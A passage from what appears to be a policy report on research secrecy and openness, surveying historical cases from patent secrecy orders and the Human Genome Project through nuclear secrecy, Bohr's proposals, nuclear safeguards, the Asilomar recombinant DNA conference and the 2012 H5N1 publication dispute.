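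So easier access brought in new people with new topics, which is what Kantrowitz meant by trial. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) found that scientists created no fewer new engineered mice after the agreements. This is evidence against the usual defence of patents, that fewer people will invent things if they can't control them afterwards. Military research differs in one important way, because mouse geneticists have no enemy who would use their papers against them.

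The sequencing of the human genome offers a similar comparison. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted each stretch of DNA online within a day of reading it. A private company, Celera, began its own sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass the data on, companies needed a licence for any product, and drug firms paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and by 2003 the project had resequenced them all.

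Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and laboratories used 3% of them in diagnostic tests, against 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, so Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, apparently without regard to how promising they were. Genes freed in 2003 were soon the subject of as many new papers as those freed in 2002, but knowledge about their links to diseases and other traits stayed roughly a year behind. Across these methods, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product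 development by 20 to 30 percent.

Celera let everyone see the genes but limited their use, and the loss came from those limits. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from Celera's competition with the public project. Soon after Celera was founded, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. If Celera caused that change, the whole field got the genome sooner.

The best measurements of actual secrecy come from the Second World War. Normally, an inventor who gets a patent publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could instead order an applicant to keep an invention secret. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. In November 1945, it simultaneously lifted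 nearly all the orders still in force.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden release of inventions from secrecy. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, but one who applied in 1945 waited only months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with ordinary ones of the same age and technical class. Among firms without government contracts for war research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited in any later patent. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but let through showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from citations in patents of the next few years and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed inventors' use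 of the ideas but did not permanently prevent it.

Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. They may have given up the research or continued it without applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely gave it up, because small firms reacted most, whereas large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets. Products also disappeared from view. Almost none of the new chemical terms in secret patents appeared in DuPont's sales catalogues in 1944 or 1946, compared with about a tenth of those in ordinary patents.

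Gross found no detectable effect on citations for firms that had war research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. If that explains the result, a closed group can keep much of the benefit of openness, provided it includes the people who would build on the idea. Kantrowitz's argument would then apply most strongly to secrets kept even from allied experts.

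The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret, since technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only after 1945. No one knows how much this hampered Germany or Japan, so Gross's figures measure some of the harm from secrecy but not how much it improved security. Five years is also too short to show whether a secret institution decays. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained in force, most of them on nuclear energy, and Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of the comparison because officials had kept them secret when they released the rest.

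## What did nuclear secrecy achieve?

The atomic bomb is a much longer test of secrecy than the wartime patents were. The United States has guarded nuclear knowledge since before it had a bomb, and its reasons have changed several times. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein lists some of them. Officials and scientists wanted to keep the Germans from thinking about nuclear chain reactions, to stop Congress from shutting down the project, to surprise Japan, to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and later to keep the bomb from other countries and from terrorists. Secrecy served some of these aims well but did very little for others.

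### Physicists who censored themselves

Physicists acting on their own were the first to keep nuclear secrets. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled to England from the Nazis, began to think about a chain reaction, in which each atomic nucleus struck by a particle would release more particles to strike other nuclei. He patented the idea and, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, had the British Patent Office withhold the patent, which was not published until 1949.

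In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real.

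By mid-March, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that fission releases neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back Columbia's papers. The group then cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, proposing that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

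Joliot refused, for reasons that Weart pieced together from the team's recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. The team could not imagine every laboratory keeping to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of Columbia's physics department. A rival who broke the pact might win the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. The team also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already made their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

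In April 1939 Joliot's group in France published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and Columbia released its own papers. The French result prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union. Joliot's refusal to withhold results had ended the restraint of all the other laboratories, and he had refused partly because he feared that somebody else would.

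Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Columbia's George Pegram sided with Szilard and it stayed secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), an AI safety institute's summary of its own report on the episode, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

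In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published a result that was an important step towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him possibly sensitive papers. A committee would decide which to hold back, and the authors would eventually get credit under the original date. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, published in 1945, that this voluntary arrangement stopped publication very effectively. Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked. He held a position in the National Academy of Sciences, his plan needed the agreement of only one country's journals, and German troops were overrunning France.

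Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue that the West was working on a bomb. In February 1941 the Soviet scientist V.A. Maslov could still base a proposal for military use of atomic energy on papers mostly published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). A year later such papers had vanished from the foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed this, concluded that the West was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. This is an example of Bostrom's warning that concealing an idea can draw attention to it. But it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies were finding out about the Western work anyway.

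### Secret from Congress, known to Moscow

When Roosevelt authorised the army to build the bomb in March 1942, he asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials took this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Wellerstein guesses that perhaps one employee in a hundred knew the project's purpose, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of his book.

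General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves that progress depended on scientists talking across specialities, and got him to allow regular meetings where division heads shared their problems. This supports Kantrowitz's view that research needs criticism. It also suggests that a closed project can supply some of that criticism if its managers allow it.

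The project's leaders had reason to keep the bomb secret from Congress, which could have cut off the money. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein calls Congress a bigger threat to the project's goal than the Germans, the Japanese or the Soviets. Groves counted seven members who had been officially told about the bomb. Patterson (1945), who supervised part of the funding, described mentioning the project to a House subcommittee "in a general way" when asking for money in secret sessions. Congressional leaders buried the sums in larger bills and told colleagues not to question them, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumours he had heard, but he gave way even though the secretary of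 war told him nothing.

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, passed on much about the bomb's design. In October 1944 the head of Soviet state security reported on efforts to learn more about uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, Merkulov, 1944). Stalin therefore knew about the bomb before Harry Truman, who learned of it only after becoming president in April 1945. The project's security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed the officers by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee, and said they had deduced its purpose on their own.

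The secret held against Germany and Japan, but neither was looking for an American bomb, because neither thought anyone could build one during the war. It failed against the Soviet Union, which Groves had meant to shut out along with every other country. It held best against American legislators and voters, and secret AI projects could have the same result. Congress could not have debated the bomb in public without telling Germany. Closed oversight was possible, since seven members did know about the bomb, but the project's leaders chose to keep that group very small.

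### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark and reached England in the autumn of 1943, where he learned how far the project had got. He joined it and at once began to worry about what would happen after the war. He set out his argument in confidential memoranda to Roosevelt and later to the State Department, and published long extracts from them in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

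Bohr predicted that any country with a large industry would before long be able to make bombs, because the project had turned out smaller than anyone might have expected and the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the materials. He concluded that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" unless governments agreed on control in time.

Bohr thought a promise not to build bombs would not be enough, because each government would suspect the others of preparing in secret and would have reason to prepare too. He therefore wanted universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He thought control was technically feasible because producing the explosive materials takes a distinctive kind of industrial effort, which inspectors could supervise if they had the right to enter.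 Since no country would accept so much intrusion for nothing, each would get a guarantee of common security and a share in peaceful atomic energy in return.

Bohr thought that openness between governments could create trust as well as result from it. Governments could judge whether the others were sincere by discussing what each was prepared to give up. He also thought the United States had to approach the Soviet Union while it was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished, because an invitation from a country that already had the weapon would look like coercion.

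In this report's terms, Bohr asked for disclosure between countries and a form of open governance, in which an international body would have the right to inspect. His proposal would have kept the dangerous materials under control, so it was not a call for open release.

Churchill received Bohr on 16 May 1944, while preparing for D-Day. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, calls the meeting a disaster, because Churchill talked to his science adviser about other matters and Bohr hardly got to explain himself. Roosevelt listened at length in August and seemed to agree with Bohr. But in September the two leaders initialled a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordering enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Churchill wrote separately that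 Bohr ought to be confined. Bohr was under suspicion mainly because an old colleague, the physicist Peter Kapitza, had written to invite him to Moscow, although British intelligence had helped Bohr write his refusal. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the note and had to ask Britain for one, according to the official edition of its text.

The note rejected something that Bohr had not proposed. As Oppenheimer explained in The New York Review of Books in 1964, Bohr wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to talk privately to Stalin first, and to inform the public only if they reached an understanding. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman instead strolled over to Stalin without his own interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

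Bohr tried again in 1948, asking Secretary of State George Marshall to have the United States offer immediate mutual openness. He argued that the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union refused it, because refusing would show that it lacked confidence in its own cause. Marshall did not make the offer. In 1950 Bohr finally appealed to the public, writing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". That year he also refused to join the Stockholm appeal to abolish nuclear weapons, because he thought any agreement had to begin with a full exchange of information.

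Governments had reasons to ignore Bohr beyond his bad luck and quiet speaking voice. Churchill rejected the premise that the weapon changed everything and called it "just a bigger bomb", according to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*. Many American politicians believed they had a secret worth keeping. Stalin was also an unlikely partner. Even Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, knew nothing about Stalin that gave "any shred of hope". In her introduction to the roundtable, Rindzevičiūtė also considers Soviet support for early international control very unlikely, given Stalin's paranoia and the secrets his government had to hide, including its 1939 agreement with Hitler to divide Poland.

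Bohr acknowledged in his letter that openness would demand more of a closed society than of an open one. His plan could work only if Soviet leaders valued security more than the secrecy that much of their power depended on. No one tested whether they did, but trying would have done less harm than Churchill feared, because Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. Roosevelt could have told the Soviets about it in confidence, and said he was willing to talk, without revealing much they didn't already know.

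### An authority to own the uranium

The American government made one serious proposal along Bohr's lines. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked a panel to work out how international control might function. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, led the panel, and Oppenheimer, one of its members, supplied much of the physics.

The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail if countries ran their own nuclear plants. The same plant can serve a power station or a weapons programme, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of owners who had every reason to mislead them. The panel proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run all the dangerous plants itself, and license countries to do only the safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine.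 Any country running its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers, and would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants on their own territory.

Under this plan, secrecy would gradually become unnecessary. The authority would control materials, while "knowledge will become general", as the report says in a passage quoted by Shapin. The practical reason, according to Wellerstein, is that thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide than facts and plans. Bohr was still dissatisfied because the plan did not make abolishing secrets central.

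Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls.

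Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without being able to check whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, which they were. The negotiations stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Supporters of international control had predicted that American secrecy would lead to an arms race. The race did follow, but that does not show that an open offer would have prevented it.

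### Knowledge born secret

Within days of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, over the objections of British officials and others. The report described how the Manhattan Project was organised, the physics of chain reactions and the basic methods of producing fissile materials. More than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it eagerly in translation.

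The Smyth Report was meant to protect other secrets by showing scientists what they could discuss and, by implication, what they could not. It focused on physics and administration and left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken most of the effort. Wellerstein argues that this emphasis helped preserve the technical secrets officials valued most. Readers came to see the bomb as a triumph of theory, which is partly why so many politicians later imagined "the secret" as something a spy could carry off on paper.

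The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote that idea into law. It created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing nuclear material and using it for power. Lawyers later described this information as "born secret" because it was restricted from the moment anyone produced it, anywhere, whereas other government information became secret only when an official classified it. Anyone who passed on restricted data to harm the United States or help a foreign country could face life in prison or death. The law also gave the government ownership of the nuclear material itself, but its broad control over knowledge was new.

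Secrecy was awkward to enforce. When physicists with no link to the project wrote magazine articles about how bombs work, the new Atomic Energy Commission could not censor a passage without confirming that it was true, so its standard reply became "no comment". In November 1949, a senator calling for tighter secrecy let slip on live television that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb. The arrest of Fuchs a few months later convinced many politicians that ideas were what mattered, and they tightened the rules again. Political vetting then made it harder for the weapons laboratories to recruit the scientists they needed.

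### Three physicists and a magazine

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how much protection nuclear secrecy still gave. The name referred to the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, starting with David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They could use published books and articles and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. To test an idea, they described an experiment in writing, and experienced weapons scientists worked out what the result would have been and sent it back.

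The team produced a design on paper in under three years, and the laboratory's experts judged that it would have worked. The physicists had used no secret information, but the government classified their results because restricted data is classified from the moment it is created.

The experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s a small, capable team could work out a basic design despite the secrecy. It is weaker evidence about secrecy in the 1940s, because the physicists could read almost twenty years of later publications, including much work on civilian power. They also got reliable answers from people who had built bombs, which a real country would have to replace with costly trials. And they didn't have to produce any uranium or plutonium, or build anything.

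In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, publicly tested the same question with the hydrogen bomb. Its reporter Howard Morland, who had little training in physics, worked from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller, the bomb's co-inventor (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*). The government went to court before publication, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article on the ground that wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a local newspaper printed a letter by another amateur with similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

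No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can punish citizens for ideas they worked out alone. The lawsuit also confirmed to every reader that Morland was close to the truth, which the Atomic Energy Commission had always tried to avoid doing. No evidence has emerged that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. This gives some support to defenders of publication, although a country that had used the article would be unlikely to say so.

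### What held other countries up

If three beginners could design a bomb, something other than the secrecy of designs must explain why so few countries have one. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that written information usually doesn't determine whether a country succeeds in getting nuclear weapons, and that cost, politics, treaties, allies and sabotage matter more. He contrasted the bomb with a computer virus, whose written code is the finished weapon. Someone who has read how to process plutonium still needs enough chemical skill to survive doing it.

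Even the Soviet Union, which had stolen designs, could not simply copy them. Soviet scientists used the material from Fuchs mainly to check and guide their own work. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the roundtable, notes that ordinary Soviet supplies such as solder and glue differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure their properties even where they had full details. Britain is an even clearer case because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of what they knew. After the 1946 Act cut off American help, Britain still needed until 1952 to build its own plants and test a bomb.

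The strongest argument Wellerstein can make for secrecy is that missing information might add a year or two to a weapons programme, giving diplomats longer to stop it. He considers this reasonable but hard to prove, and doubts that the delay is large. According to Shapin, he has said that if all the secrecy ended tomorrow "the world would not measurably become more dangerous".

That may go too far, because some nuclear knowledge is about how to make the materials for a bomb. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, from a European consortium to Pakistan, giving its programme a considerable head start. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Libya, which never got a working enrichment plant from them and gave up in 2003. In the 1980s Iraq revived an enrichment method from the Manhattan Project that the United States had long since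 declassified. Stolen or published knowledge helped countries that had engineers to use it. The record supports guarding enrichment technology much more strongly than guarding the general principles of a bomb, which have received at least as much attention.

Secrecy also did harm at home. Wellerstein thinks it kept most Americans from knowing how many weapons their government was building, and that this affected the size of the stockpile. The number passed 31,000 in the 1960s, but the government did not publish the full yearly figures until 2010. The Soviet Union built even more, so the arms race would have pushed the American total up even without secrecy. But voters could hardly object to numbers they had never seen, and many people still assume the subject is too secret to discuss. Wellerstein says even scholars avoid the question of whether a president alone should be able to order a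 nuclear attack, although much of the relevant information is public.

### Counting uranium without seeing the bomb

Part of what Bohr wanted exists today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify this through checks called safeguards. Each government declares all its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the declaration, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. If material is missing, the agency reports it to the member governments.

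Inspectors need to know what a plant is doing, but they rarely need to know how its machines work. Centrifuge plants made it hard to separate the two, because an inspector who examined the machines might take knowledge of their design back to their own country. In the early 1980s, the countries that had such plants or were developing them agreed on a compromise. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year and look for changes in the pipework that would suggest someone was making weapons material. They could not look inside the centrifuges, so the owners could open their activities to inspection without revealing the designs.

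This is much narrower than Bohr's open world. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection, and the agency keeps most of what it learns confidential, so the public has to rely on its conclusions. Safeguards also worked badly at first against governments that did not declare everything. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while building undeclared plants elsewhere, which inspectors found only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and collect dust to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

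North Korea's case shows that inspectors can find out a lot but do little about it. In 1992 they analysed samples from the country's plants and found signs that it had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. They caught the false declaration without learning or revealing how to build a bomb. North Korea refused to let them see two further sites, left the treaty in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

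## How did biology decide what to keep back?

Nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium because making it takes a large and distinctive plant. Biology has no equivalent, because microbes multiply by themselves and a tank that grows one strain for a vaccine can grow another for a weapon. Biologists were also used to sharing bacteria and manuscripts openly. When some of them began to worry about their own experiments in the early 1970s, they postponed the experiments and publicly explained why, whereas Szilard had tried to keep nuclear research secret.

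### The pause of 1974

By 1973 researchers could make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already shelved a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues had asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got out. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until the hazards were clearer. These were, broadly, experiments that might make bacteria more dangerous and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

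Szilard's pact had collapsed within weeks, but Berg had several advantages. The signers included leaders of the field, who had the most to lose by waiting. They asked researchers to delay a few experiments, whereas Szilard had wanted physicists to hold back their best results while they were competing for credit. Berg's request was also public, so nobody had to trust a private arrangement.

The signers also called for an international meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues convened it at a conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as they describe in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (1975). About 140 people came, most of them biologists. Reporters could attend if they held their stories until the end.

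In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers wrote that the new methods had no practical application yet but would surely have some. They recommended that most work resume, with containment matched to its estimated risk. Containment could be physical, using barriers such as filtered cabinets and sealed rooms, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed not to do a few experiments, because no existing laboratory was safe enough.

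Nobody had measured the risks, so the categories were educated guesses. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that provisional advice would become law. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a laboratory could face lawsuits if someone fell ill. The next day most participants voted for the rules.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for everyone it funded. It relaxed them within a few years, after many experiments had done no apparent harm. Either the precautions worked or the danger was small, and the record can't show which. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and requires less paperwork for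 low-risk work. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the proposal as under consideration.

### The neighbours of the laboratory

At Asilomar, scientists set both the agenda and the rules. The organisers limited discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. With a wider agenda, they might well have failed to agree on any rules in four days. But they wanted to get back to work, and they were deciding how much risk everyone else would bear. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader implications as still controversial.

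The public demanded a say a year later. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier recombinant work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings and asked for a halt to such experiments. It then appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council made these safeguards local law.

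This was open governance of the kind Kantrowitz wanted. The residents learned enough to judge the safeguards without learning how to engineer a bacterium. They also had power, because the council could have banned the work. The new law did not drive research away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Cambridge was a favourable case, however, because it was a single city with two great universities and the laboratory had no reason to hide its work. NIH soon added members from outside science to its own advisory committee, which met in public.

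### A treaty without inspectors

Asilomar left out biological weapons, which a treaty already seemed to cover. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting, commits its members never to develop, produce or stockpile them. It has no inspectors, partly because many governments thought germs made poor weapons, and because verification looked hopeless when the same equipment served medicine and war. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

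The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it was expanding its weapons programme as the treaty came into force. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet molecular biologist, had followed Western work on genetic engineering and urged his government to use the new methods for weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Open publication did help this secret programme, but Soviet scientists could have developed much of the science themselves, and Western biologists could hardly have kept their field's basic methods secret.

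In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away the hospital records. Some American scientists found the story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons. After President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson's team interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The treaty banning biological weapons gave outsiders no right to inspect the site in 1979, when the evidence was fresh.

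Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This objection is stronger for biological laboratories than for centrifuge plants, because the incriminating evidence may be a vial in a freezer next to a company's most valuable strains. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system.

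### Sharing within a day

Weapons were not the main worry for most biological knowledge, and the Human Genome Project, the largest project in the field's history, was more open than science normally is. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should post any stretch of DNA sequence longer than about a thousand letters online, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

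Scientists usually share data only after publishing a paper. The project's members gave up that head start so that dozens of laboratories in several countries could avoid duplicating work, and because some members feared that centres would patent what they sequenced. The main funders made rapid release a condition of their grants. Williams's study of the genes that Celera restricted suggests how valuable the rule was.

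The project could share so freely because its data came from anonymous volunteers and posed little danger. When researchers began linking DNA to particular people's health records, NIH stopped putting everything online. From 2007 it kept such records in a database that scientists had to apply to use. A year later, geneticists showed that someone who had a person's DNA could often use a study's published averages to tell whether that person had taken part. NIH then made scientists apply for those averages too. In December 2025 it proposed tighter controls, which Harvard Medical School lists as unfinished. Biology thus had a working system of tiered access, with some data public and other data available only to approved users, but it had built that system to protect privacy.

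### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Each group had made a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn whether the virus might evolve this ability in nature.

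The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can only advise, whether the journals should print the papers. In 2005 the board had supported publishing work that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus. This time it recommended heavy cuts. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, only selected scientists would have received the full information. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota, lists bioterrorism and the risk of an accidental release as the board's reasons. Because two laboratories already had the viruses, cutting the papers could only reduce the risk of an accident elsewhere, by limiting how many other laboratories repeated the work.

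The board's members stood by their advice in a joint statement in February 2012, which Healio's *NSABB defends decision to not publicize details of engineered virulent H5N1 strain* (2012) summarises. *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to make the cuts if the government developed a way to handle the withheld material, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

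No mechanism existed for sharing the details only with selected scientists, and one proved hard to arrange. Someone had to decide which scientists should get them, in which countries, and what would happen if one of them passed the information on. Countries with bird flu outbreaks had supplied virus samples and could expect to see the results. American policy since 1985 had been to classify basic research or leave it unrestricted, with little in between, and someone might have used a freedom of information request to obtain an unclassified copy from a government office. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export that needed a permit. CIDRAP reported in April that Fouchier intended to submit the revised paper without one, but he eventually applied for a permit and got it.

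Flu specialists were also coming to favour publication. In February, a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported printing both papers in full, according to MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers*. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, attended and was reportedly disappointed.

On 29 and 30 March the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. The board explained, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012), that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance, and that pandemic preparation depended on countries sharing information freely.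 NIH accepted the advice, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

When the board reversed its advice, it had new information, including a clearer account of how the Rotterdam virus affected ferrets, but it also had no workable way to carry out its first recommendation. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the first advice was wrong. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused the organisers of arranging the meeting to produce the answer they wanted. By then many people had read the drafts, so even a perfect system of redaction would have started late.

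Nobody is known to have misused either paper. Supporters say surveillance teams learned from the work which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and health agencies have used lists of such mutations to assess new strains. Critics answer that an unfamiliar virus can become dangerous through other mutations, and that safer experiments could have provided much of the same knowledge. They think the important decision should come before anyone makes the virus, and American policy has since moved in that direction.

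### From papers to grants

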